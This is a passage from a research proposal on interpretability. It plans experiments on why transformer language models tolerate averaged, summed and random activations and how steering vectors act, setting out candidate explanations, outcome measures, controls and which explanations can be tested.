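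*Normalisation.* The reduced version should still normalise the queries and keys to keep training stable. Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 models without LayerNorm would be good enough for a trial run.

*Dropout.* Liu and colleagues trained models with dropout, without it, and with it for only the first 35% of training. Adding the third kind to the experiment would show whether any benefit lasts after dropout is turned off.

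*Data variety.* The models would train on the two artificial corpora proposed earlier, a varied one with 80% of the possible combinations of topic, tone and language and a narrow one with 20%. The same test would be used for all models, with only combinations that appear in neither corpus.

Counting the pairings directly is safer than relying on a standard measure. Compound divergence, for example, measures how differently a training set and a test set combine the same parts, and a higher value is supposed to mean a harder test. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) kept the test fixed and added new building blocks to the training set. The divergence rose, even though the new training set helped the model more.

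*Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to vary the data with less compute by restarting training from a saved checkpoint and changing the text that follows. This experiment would need a very early checkpoint, because OLMo's persona vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining.

#### The composed activations

Each model would receive averages, sums and random vectors of matching size. Let h be the ordinary activation of the main text. Every composed activation has the form

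cos θ · h + sin θ · |h| · d,

where d has length 1 and is perpendicular to h. For an average, d is the perpendicular part of another text's activation a, rescaled to length 1. For a sum, it is the perpendicular part of a difference a − b, and for a random vector it is drawn at random. If h and a are equally long and 60° apart, their average lies 30° from h, so the sum and the random vector should also use θ = 30°. All three then have the same length and lie equally far from h.

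The researchers would make these changes before layers 2, 6 and 10, once at a middle position and once at the last. They should compare results only between models changed at the same layer, because *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* finds that plateaus get flatter with every layer after the change. To test normalisation, they would also add vectors 1, 3 and 10 times as long as h without restoring the original length.

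#### Outcome measures

Fluency needs a measure that takes account of how much each model has learned:

damage = (loss after the addition − ordinary loss) / (loss before training − ordinary loss).

With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the loss before training is about 10.8. If a trained model has a loss of 3.5 and an addition raises it to 4.2, the damage is 0.7/7.3, or about 10% of the improvement from training. The formula is rightly undefined for an untrained network, which has no improvement to lose.

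The content score would measure blending. The steepest slope of the relative distance would distinguish a blend from a switch, since that slope is 1 when the distance changes in a straight line and much higher when it jumps.

Another test would show whether later layers treat a composed activation like an ordinary one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* pushed activations towards random ones and recorded how far each could go before the activation at layer 11 moved a distance of 20. Repeating this test starting from averages and sums of activations would show how wide a plateau surrounds them.

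#### Controls

Replacing h with a would show what an ordinary activation does in an unfamiliar context. Testing vectors for other concepts and vectors from shuffled texts would show whether the effect is specific. The experiment also needs many vectors of each type, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the model's sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, varied by a factor of up to 70 between directions.

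Tests should also add each vector to many different texts, because its effect can depend on the context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that adding a vector made a model more likely to answer "yes" in simple contexts. On questions about chakras, adding the same vector had one effect when there was no preceding text and the opposite effect after a full conversation.

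A vector can also promote particular words instead of the concept behind them. In one test, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them. The content score should therefore include a test with changed labels.

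Dropout makes small models worse at predicting text, and the other changes may too. The researchers should compare checkpoints with equal loss, so that a difference in ability can't explain a difference in tolerance.

#### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Predicted pattern | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | All eight kinds of model respond alike, at every stage of training | Content scores that depend on training or on the concept |
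| Linear representations | A vector's content score is similar in every text and grows steadily with its size | High content scores for vectors whose effect varies from text to text |
| Layer normalisation | Without it, additions 3 or 10 times as long as h do far more damage | Equal damage at every size |
| Dropout | Models trained with it suffer less damage, especially from random vectors | Equal damage at equal loss |
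| Error correction | Random vectors change the output less than meaningful ones, with or without dropout | Equal effects at the same angle |
| Diverse text | Varied text raises content scores on the missing pairings, and sums do better than averages | Equal scores from both corpora |
| Mixed states | Averages do less damage than sums and have plateaus as wide as those of ordinary activations | Averages that do no better than sums |

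### Rivals and parts of one answer

Two explanations conflict if they predict opposite results for the same measurement. The mixed-state and diversity explanations conflict over why models tolerate averaged activations. A model does not need to generalise to an average that already resembles activations from training, but that resemblance cannot explain why an average works if it contains conflicting values that no text combines. Dropout and the model's own interference conflict less directly, because both could train the same kind of error correction and a model may have learned from both.

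Other explanations describe different steps of one process, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others. Varied text could lead a model to learn features that work in many contexts. The model would represent those features linearly, and the residual stream would carry them to later layers. Normalisation would limit the size of those layers' inputs, and thresholds would remove some of the remaining interference.

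The experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* fits this combined account. It added a task's vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at progressively later layers, in two models and on four word tasks. It found no evidence that the models quickly turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task. The vector's effect apparently depended on it staying in the residual stream, where several later layers could use it.

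Comparing the eight kinds of model would show which causes depend on each other. If varied text raises the content score by 2 points both with and without normalisation, the two contribute separately. If it raises the score by 2 points with normalisation but has no effect without it, the benefit of varied text depends on normalisation.

### Explanations that are too loose to fail

Several explanations, as usually stated, are compatible with almost any result. The clearest example is the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, because if a vector fails, people can always say it was the wrong direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed vectors for evil from descriptions, dialogues and stories. All of these vectors could steer the model, even though their cosine similarities with one another were below 0.5. If one concept can have several directions this different, a fair test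 requires choosing the vector, the layer and the texts in advance.

Error correction can also explain any result. If an addition to the activations doesn't change the output, one can say the model corrected an error, and if it does, that the model preserved a signal. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid this problem by choosing candidate features in advance and predicting that the model will respond more to them than to their mixtures. They acknowledge that plateaus might reflect general robustness rather than error correction.

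The mixed-state explanation often relies on a composed activation being "close" to ordinary ones, which is vague without a maximum distance. That maximum could be the distance between the activations of two paraphrases, measured against the nearest ordinary activation. The diversity explanation also needs a numerical threshold, because otherwise someone could call any corpus varied enough after steering succeeds and too narrow after it fails.

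The training-noise explanation is easy to test if noise means dropout, but not if it includes gradient noise. The architectural explanation is untestable if it means only that the residual stream makes tolerance possible, because that is compatible with every success and every failure in a transformer. The stronger claim that the residual stream is sufficient for tolerance is testable, and the differences between concepts in OLMo contradict it. Testing whether the stream is necessary would require training language models without one.
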